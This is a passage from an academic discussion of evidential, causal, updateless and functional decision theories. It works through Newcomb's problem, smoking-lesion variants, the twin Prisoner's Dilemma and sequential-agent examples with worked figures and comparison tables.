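and similarly when the hidden state is absent. Slips towards an act must be as common as slips away from it, whichever state holds. The prisoners violate this condition. Suppose they are equally likely to have both decided to confess or both decided to stay silent. Then with the figures above, the probability that the other confesses and a prisoner confesses by mistake is 0.5 × 0.04 = 0.02. The probability that the other confesses and the prisoner stays silent by mistake is only 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.005.

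Armendt quotes Eells and Sober as replying that decision theory isn't meant for such agents. If someone believes that his act will fit the correlation whatever he decides, they argue, he shouldn't think of himself as facing a decision. They add that EDT fares worse than CDT only to the extent that the agent shouldn't be applying standards of rational decision.

Jeffrey later takes a similar view in *Decision*, where he doubts that Newcomb's problem and the Prisoner's Dilemma between people who think alike are decision problems. In his view, such a prisoner is ignorant of what is moving her, not undecided about what to do.

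Armendt answers that slips can violate the condition without making the act inevitable. He thinks decision theory applies as long as deliberation makes some difference to what an agent does. The figures above support him, since each prisoner carries out his decision 95 per cent of the time and EDT still rejects a decision to confess.

### The trembling hand

Demski's smoking robots would smoke if they knew their own decisions, because their tastes affect their actions only through those decisions. Demski noted that this might not hold for a lesion that worked more like a trembling hand and made people smoke after they had decided not to.

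An invented example can use the payoffs and cancer rates of the smoking lesion problem, with half the population carrying the lesion. Among people who decide to abstain, 20 per cent of carriers and 5 per cent of non-carriers smoke anyway. People who decide to smoke do so, apart from rare slips that are equally common among carriers and non-carriers.

For someone who has decided to abstain, the probability of the lesion is 0.8 if she smokes and about 0.46 if she doesn't. EDT scores smoking at −64 and abstaining at about −47, so she is content with her decision. But if she has decided to smoke, her act is no evidence of the lesion. EDT then scores smoking at −40 and abstaining at −50, so she is content with that decision too. CDT scores smoking 10 points above abstaining in both cases.

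This version avoids Demski's objection that the classic problem is ill-posed, because carriers would still smoke more often than non-carriers even if everyone in a population of EDT agents decided to abstain. It also doesn't require a badly designed agent, since everyone can know her own utility function and decision.

Demski suggested that the lesion's influence might count as downstream in a case like this. For someone who has decided to abstain, learning that she had the lesion would raise her probability of smoking, so his Law of Logical Causality would count the lesion as an effect of her act. CDT would then also advise her to abstain. But the lesion was there before she acted, and smoking did not cause it, so the rule seems as wrong here as it did in the termite case.

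The disagreement disappears if she scores her decision instead of her act. The lesion affects only what happens after she decides, so its probability is 0.5 whatever she decides. Deciding to smoke is worth about −40. Deciding to abstain is worth 0.125 × 10 − 50 = −48.75, since she will smoke anyway one time in eight. EDT and CDT agree on both scores, so updateless EDT and updateless CDT both choose a policy of smoking.

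Jeffrey's own definition of an act gives this approach some support. Skyrms quotes him as defining an act as something "within the agent's power to make true if he pleases". If the agent's hand may tremble, her decision meets this definition better than her act does.

Scoring decisions helps the prisoners less. If a prisoner's decision is no evidence about the other's, deciding to confess scores higher under both theories. For example, if the other has decided to confess, deciding to confess is worth −3.90 and deciding to stay silent −9.45. But if the prisoner expects the other to have made the same decision, EDT scores deciding to confess at −3.90 and deciding to stay silent at −1.20, so it recommends silence, as it did before van Fraassen added slips.

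### What better self-knowledge would remove

Better self-knowledge would end the disagreement between CDT and EDT over the smoking robots. It would also end their disagreement over Newcomb's problem if the predictor can't foresee the random draw. The two theories already agree about the mission.

Slips are harder to deal with because an agent can't discover their causes by introspection. The trembling-hand smoker could know her own mind perfectly and still need a scan to learn whether she has the lesion. The prisoners would need to know whether something was about to interfere with them. Huttegger concludes that CDT and EDT conflict only when an agent expects not to be fully effective, which is true of an agent that expects to slip.

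The undetectable influence can also come before the decision. Armendt imagines someone who believes that in a random 1 per cent of his decision problems, space aliens influence his choice in a way he can't detect beforehand. In the other 99 per cent, he chooses for himself and may be perfectly rational, but he never knows which kind of problem he is facing. If decision theory applied only to agents who knew that nothing else was influencing their choices, it would never apply to him, even when he chooses for himself.

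## Is the treatment of hidden variables what makes a theory causal or evidential?

For a single act, CDT weights the hidden states by P(s) and EDT by P(s | a). This suggests classifying a theory as evidential if considering an act changes the agent's beliefs about hidden variables upstream of the act, and as causal if it doesn't. The test works for one act on an agreed causal diagram. It becomes less clear when the agent has several choices to make, chooses a policy, or is not the only thing in the world running its decision procedure.

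### Several choices in a row

Everitt and colleagues study an agent that alternates between acting and observing for a fixed number of steps. The hidden state *s* may now influence every act and observation. The agent's model of the world assigns probabilities to its own future acts, as it does to other events.

Write *h* for everything that has happened so far, *a* for the next act, *e* for the observation that follows and u(e) for the utility of that observation. The value of an act is then

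V(h, a) = Σₑ P(e | ...) · [u(e) + V(h, a, e)]

where V(h, a, e) is the value of continuing with the agent's policy after that. There are three ways to fill in the probability of the next observation:

Causal: P(e | h, do(a))

Action-evidential: P(e | h, a)

Policy-evidential: P(e | h, a, π)

π stands for the acts the policy prescribes from the next step onwards. The corresponding weights for the hidden state are P(s | h), P(s | h, a) and P(s | h, a, π). Since h includes the agent's past acts, even a CDT agent treats its acts as evidence about itself once it has taken them.

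EDT splits in two because an agent can take either its next act or its whole plan as evidence. CDT doesn't split. Intervening on the later acts removes their tables from the product, and the probabilities of the later observations then sum to one. What remains is

Σₛ P(s | h) · P(e | s, h, a)

which is the same as for an intervention on the next act alone. Conditioning on later acts keeps their tables, and those depend on the hidden state and on whatever the agent will have observed by then.

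Policy-evidential agents can therefore disagree with the other two even when there is no uncertainty about the hidden state. Suppose the probability of rain tomorrow is 0.5 and, according to the agent's model, it will carry an umbrella with probability 0.9 if it rains and 0.2 if it doesn't. If the agent plans to carry the umbrella whether or not it rains, conditioning on that plan raises the probability of rain to 0.45 / 0.55, or about 0.82, because rain affects what the agent does tomorrow, though not what it does today. The agent may then call off a picnic for no good reason.

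Everitt and colleagues require policies to be time consistent, meaning that the agent would still choose each act when the time came. This requirement mostly stops an agent from planning something bizarre for rainy days to make rain less likely. It doesn't help with the umbrella if carrying one is the best act in both kinds of weather.

### The kitten and the doctor

The main example replaces the smoking lesion with a parasite that makes people fond of cats. Half the population has it. Infected people pet a kitten with probability 0.8 and healthy people with probability 0.2. Petting is worth +1 and the illness −10. With a single choice, petting scores −7 and not petting −2 under EDT, while under CDT they score −4 and −5.

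In the longer version, the agent first decides whether to see a doctor, which cures the parasite but lowers the agent's utility by 4. If the agent doesn't see the doctor, it always meets a kitten when healthy but meets one with probability only 0.2 when infected. Neither evidential agent would pet the kitten.

According to Everitt and colleagues, the action-evidential agent values staying away from the doctor at −4.3, so it goes, while the policy-evidential agent values staying away at −3.5, so it stays away. They explain that the policy-evidential agent knows it would not pet a kitten and takes this as evidence that it is healthy.

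The arithmetic doesn't quite support that explanation. The agent has to perform a second act even if no kitten appears, when the act changes nothing, and the model gives each of the two possible acts probability 0.5. Conditioning on this idle act halves the weight of the histories in which the agent is infected and meets no kitten. Without the idle act, the probability of infection given the plan is 0.42 / 0.82, or about 0.51, so staying away is worth −5.1 and the agent goes to the doctor after all.

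The explanation does work if the agent conditions on a lasting disposition not to pet kittens, which it has whether or not it meets one. The probability of infection given that disposition is 0.2, so staying away is worth −2.

| What the agent takes as evidence before its first choice | Value of staying away | Sees the doctor for −4? |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (CDT) | −4.4 | Yes |
| Its next act | −4.3 | Yes |
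| All its acts, including the idle one | −3.5 | No |
| All its acts that matter | −5.1 | Yes |
| A disposition not to pet kittens | −2 | No |

"Updating on the policy" can mean updating on the acts the agent will perform or on the rule that produces them. These two updates differ when the hidden state affects which situations the agent will meet.

### Paying not to know

In another example, the agent may look into the opaque box in Newcomb's problem before choosing, and the predictor is right 99 per cent of the time. An evidential agent that looks will take both boxes, as it does when both are transparent.

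Leaving the box closed and taking it alone is worth $990,000 to either evidential agent. Looking and then taking both is worth $501,000 to the action-evidential agent and $11,000 to the policy-evidential one. The action-evidential agent would therefore pay up to $489,000 to avoid free information, and the policy-evidential agent up to $979,000. A CDT agent doesn't care whether it looks, because it takes both boxes either way.

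CDT agents will pay to commit themselves to taking one box. Suppose the agent can spend $300,000 on a contract that fines it $2,000 for taking both boxes, and can sign before the predictor predicts. The CDT agent signs, because it expects $700,000 with the contract and $501,000 without it. Evidential agents see no need for the contract, since they expect to take one box anyway.

### The same statistics with a different diagram

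The simple test assumes that someone has already decided which variables are hidden and upstream. Everitt and colleagues show that this choice affects CDT but not EDT. They merge a model's several hidden states into one and move the uncertainty into the chance of each observation. Every probability that links acts and observations stays the same.

In the one-step kitten problem, the merged model leaves out the parasite and gives illness a probability of 0.8 after petting and 0.2 after not petting. EDT still scores petting at −7 and not petting at −2. CDT now gives the same scores, instead of −4 and −5, because the model has no variable left for CDT to hold fixed. A CDT agent using this model treats illness as an effect of petting the kitten.

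A CDT agent with the wrong diagram can therefore behave exactly like an EDT agent. CDT is causal because the agent judges that the hidden state influences the act and not the reverse. The agent has to make that judgement before it can hold anything fixed. Everitt and colleagues say that the general question of what to put in the hidden state is open.

### Functional decision theory

Yudkowsky and Soares's functional decision theory (FDT) uses a different diagram. It treats an agent's decision process as a mathematical function that turns beliefs and goals into an act. The agent asks which output of this function would lead to the best result, given that anything else computing the same function will get the same output.

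Yudkowsky and Soares use the analogy of two calculators on opposite sides of the world. If one displays 7336 as the sum of 6288 and 1048, the other almost certainly will too, although neither affects the other. They call this relation "subjunctive dependence", meaning that the behaviour of both machines depends on the same function. A predictor with an accurate model of the agent is related to the agent in a similar way, so when the agent imagines its function giving a different output, it also imagines a different prediction.

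FDT takes account of correlations of this kind and ignores those that are merely statistical. An FDT agent takes one box in Newcomb's problem because it expects $990,000 from one box and $11,000 from both. It also smokes in the smoking lesion problem, because the lesion doesn't compute the agent's decision. In one version of that problem, smoking is worth $1,000, escaping cancer is worth $1,000,000, and the lesion predicts cancer with 99 per cent accuracy. The agent assigns the same probability *p* to cancer whether or not it smokes, so smoking is better by $1,000.

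Because the stakes in the two problems are the same, Allan Gibbard and William Harper argued that a rational agent must treat them alike, either taking one box and not smoking or taking both boxes and smoking. FDT distinguishes the problems by how each correlation arises, which can't be determined from the payoffs or the probabilities.

It isn't always obvious which side of this line a case falls on. A predictor that simulates the agent is clearly like the second calculator. A predictor that only checks for a gene common among people who take one box is more like the lesion, and an FDT agent should then take both boxes, even if the gene predicts choices just as accurately. Many real predictors, such as employers judging applicants, presumably do some of both.

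The hunter in Demski's example is like the lesion, since he doesn't predict what the robots will do. FDT should therefore recommend the same action as CDT for the robots, under both the original and the reversed payoffs.

### One diagram for six theories

*Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli, 2023) expresses all these theories in one formalism. In a mechanised causal graph, each ordinary variable has an extra parent, its mechanism, which sets the variable's probability table. The mechanism of an act is the agent's decision rule, which for a single decision is the same as the agent's policy. In Newcomb's problem, an arrow runs from the rule to the act, and a path runs from the rule through the predictor's mechanism to the prediction.

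Writing *D* for the act, *R* for the rule and *o* for the agent's observations, the theories calculate these expectations:

EDT: E[U | D, o]

CDT: E[U | do(D), o]

Updateless EDT: E[U | R]

Updateless CDT: E[U | do(R)]

FDT: E[U | do(R)], on a logical diagram

The last two formulas look identical, but they differ on whether changing the agent's rule affects its copies. Suppose two players run the same source code in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Updateless CDT uses the physical reading, in which changing a player's rule means changing how the code compiles on that player's machine, so the twin is unaffected. FDT uses the logical reading, in which changing the rule means changing how the code compiles everywhere, so the twin's rule is downstream of the change.

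There is also a sixth combination, "updateful FDT", which chooses an act in the light of its observations but uses logical causes. MacDermott and colleagues give these verdicts:

| Theory | Newcomb's problem | Transparent boxes | Identical twin |
|---|---|---|---|
| EDT | One box | Both boxes | Cooperate |
| CDT | Both boxes | Both boxes | Defect |
| Updateful FDT | One box | Both boxes | Cooperate |
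| Updateless EDT | One box | One box | Cooperate |
| Updateless CDT | One box | One box | Defect |
| FDT | One box | One box | Cooperate |

In the transparent-box problem, whether the prediction is upstream depends on what the agent is choosing. It is upstream of the act, because the agent sees whether the second box is full before it acts, but downstream of the rule, because the prediction depends on the rule. CDT holds the prediction fixed and updateless CDT doesn't, although both intervene on a physical causal diagram. To get the updateless verdict, the agent has to choose a rule and also stop conditioning on what it sees. An agent that chose a rule but still took the full box as given would take the extra thousand.

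Drawing the prediction as an effect of the rule also prevents a contradiction. An agent that follows the rule "take one box only if the second box is empty" would falsify any prediction of its act that the boxes revealed. But a predictor can still foresee how this agent would respond to a full box, because the rule specifies that response.

### Where updateless EDT and FDT part

MacDermott and colleagues think that updateless EDT is "probably an adequate substitute for FDT", because the two seem to disagree only on problems, such as the smoking lesion, that philosophers doubt are well defined. If the lesion influences what the agent wants, the diagram has an arrow from the lesion to the rule, so updateless EDT treats the rule as evidence about the lesion, but FDT doesn't.

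Demski's robots have this structure, and he designed them to make the problem well defined. The exception is therefore more serious than the remark suggests, at least for agents that can't observe their own utility functions. If the lesion instead works like a trembling hand, the rule gives no evidence about it, and FDT recommends smoking, as both updateless theories do.

Part of the case for updateless EDT concerns what an agent would have to find out. An EDT agent can learn its probabilities by watching similar agents, whereas a CDT agent needs something like a randomized trial, in which an experimenter assigns acts in a way no predictor could have foreseen. For updateless CDT, the experimenter would assign rules instead of acts. MacDermott and colleagues point out that nobody can yet say, even in principle, how an FDT agent could discover what would follow if its function had a different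 output. The idea is intuitive enough for twins and calculators, but no formal theory supports it.

The table below shows how each theory treats three hidden variables that the agent doesn't already know. "Holds fixed" means the variable keeps the probability it had before the agent considered its options.

| Theory | A cause of the act, such as a lesion | The utility function | The output of the decision procedure |
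|---|---|---|---|
| EDT | Updates on it | Updates on it | Updates on it |
| CDT | Holds it fixed | Holds it fixed | Holds it fixed |
| Updateless EDT | Updates on it if it influences the choice of policy | Updates on it | Conditions on each possible policy |
| Updateless CDT | Holds it fixed | Holds it fixed | Intervenes on the agent's own policy and holds copies fixed |
| FDT | Holds it fixed | Holds it fixed | Intervenes on it wherever something computes it |

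The first two columns divide the theories into an evidential group and a causal group, as the simple test predicts, but the last column doesn't. FDT uses an intervention, as a causal theory should, and that intervention affects the prediction and the twin's choice. CDT holds both of these fixed, while EDT treats the agent's choice as evidence about them.

### Recovering causes from statistics

EDT makes no use of causes, which seems a serious handicap for an agent that has to tell effects from mere correlations. Its defenders can reply that a causal diagram implies many statistical facts, and that an agent needs only those facts to make decisions. In the barometer example, once we know the air pressure, reading the needle doesn't help us predict the storm any better. An EDT agent can believe this without any view about what causes what.

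A correlation between the needle and the storm doesn't fix the direction of the arrow between them, since either could cause the other. But the agent's own decisions are part of its world too, and the two diagrams have different statistics once they include a node for the decision to turn the needle, provided that nothing hidden links that decision to the weather. Decisions to turn the needle would go together with storms if the needle caused the storm, but not if the storm moved the needle.

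So an EDT agent whose beliefs fit a causal diagram, and who conditions on all the inputs to its decision, will agree with a CDT agent who uses the same diagram. This is the screening-off result again. But an agent can have the right diagram without knowing the values of those inputs, so the diagram wouldn't help Demski's robots.

A robot could try to get around this by asking what it would do if it knew whether it was on the list. With the original payoffs, a smoke-lover would smoke either way. That is a sensible reason to smoke, but it isn't an EDT calculation. This reasoning also gives no answer with the reversed payoffs, where a smoke-lover would smoke if it knew it was on the list and abstain if it knew it wasn't.

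The causes an EDT agent recovers may also differ from the ones a CDT agent considers. Someone who hasn't added 6288 and 1048 can know everything relevant about how two calculators work and still learn from one what the other will display. To represent this correlation in a causal diagram, she has to add a node for the sum, with arrows to both displays. An agent that hasn't finished deliberating needs a similar node for its own decision, with arrows to its act and its twin's.

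An EDT agent with this diagram resembles an FDT agent. If it knows its utilities and its other inputs but not yet its output, it smokes, takes one box from a predictor that simulates it, and cooperates with its twin. Applying Demski's Law of Logical Causality to CDT produces similar diagrams. An ordinary EDT agent still differs from an FDT agent in problems like XOR blackmail, where it updates on the letter and pays.

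### Conditioning on other people's decisions

Statistics about a decision help an agent only if the decision is its own. Prediction markets can estimate what will happen if a government adopts a policy, and voters might use the estimates to decide what to support.

Suppose the probability that a recession is coming is 0.5. The government adopts a spending programme with probability 0.8 if a recession is coming and 0.2 if not. Without the programme, unemployment will be 9 per cent in a recession and 5 per cent otherwise, and the programme lowers it by one point in either case. An accurate market predicts unemployment of 7.2 per cent if the government adopts the programme and 5.8 per cent if it doesn't. A voter who relies on the difference between these predictions will oppose the programme even though it lowers unemployment.

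The government may know all the inputs to its decision, in which case the decision gives it no new information about the recession, though the voter doesn't know those inputs. A careful EDT voter would condition on her own support instead of the government's decision, but the market doesn't estimate the chance of a recession given her support.

### Common causes are not enough

The screening-off result requires that an agent using EDT know the inputs to its act. This is different from knowing the common causes of the act and the outcome, because knowing the inputs can matter even when there is no common cause.

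Suppose two genes are inherited independently. Half the population has a gene that raises the probability of smoking from 0.1 to 0.9, and a tenth has a gene that causes a lung disease. A clinic admits everyone who has at least one of these genes. A patient at the clinic doesn't know which of the two she has, or whether she has both. She values smoking at −10 and the disease at −100.

Her act and the disease have no common cause. Among the clinic's patients, however, someone who doesn't smoke probably lacks the smoking gene, and must then have the other one to have been admitted. The probability of the disease gene is 0.11 if she smokes and 0.53 if she doesn't. EDT scores smoking at −21 and abstaining at −53, so it tells her to smoke a cigarette that she won't enjoy. CDT scores smoking at −28 and abstaining at −18. (As in the smoking lesion problem, the figures have to describe people who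 don't all follow EDT.)

This doesn't conflict with the screening-off result, because the smoking gene is an input to her act and she doesn't know whether she has it. If she found out, smoking would give her no further evidence about the disease, and abstaining would score 10 points higher under both theories. If she instead chose a policy before admission, the probability of the disease gene would be 0.1 whatever she planned to do, so updateless EDT and updateless CDT would both recommend not smoking.
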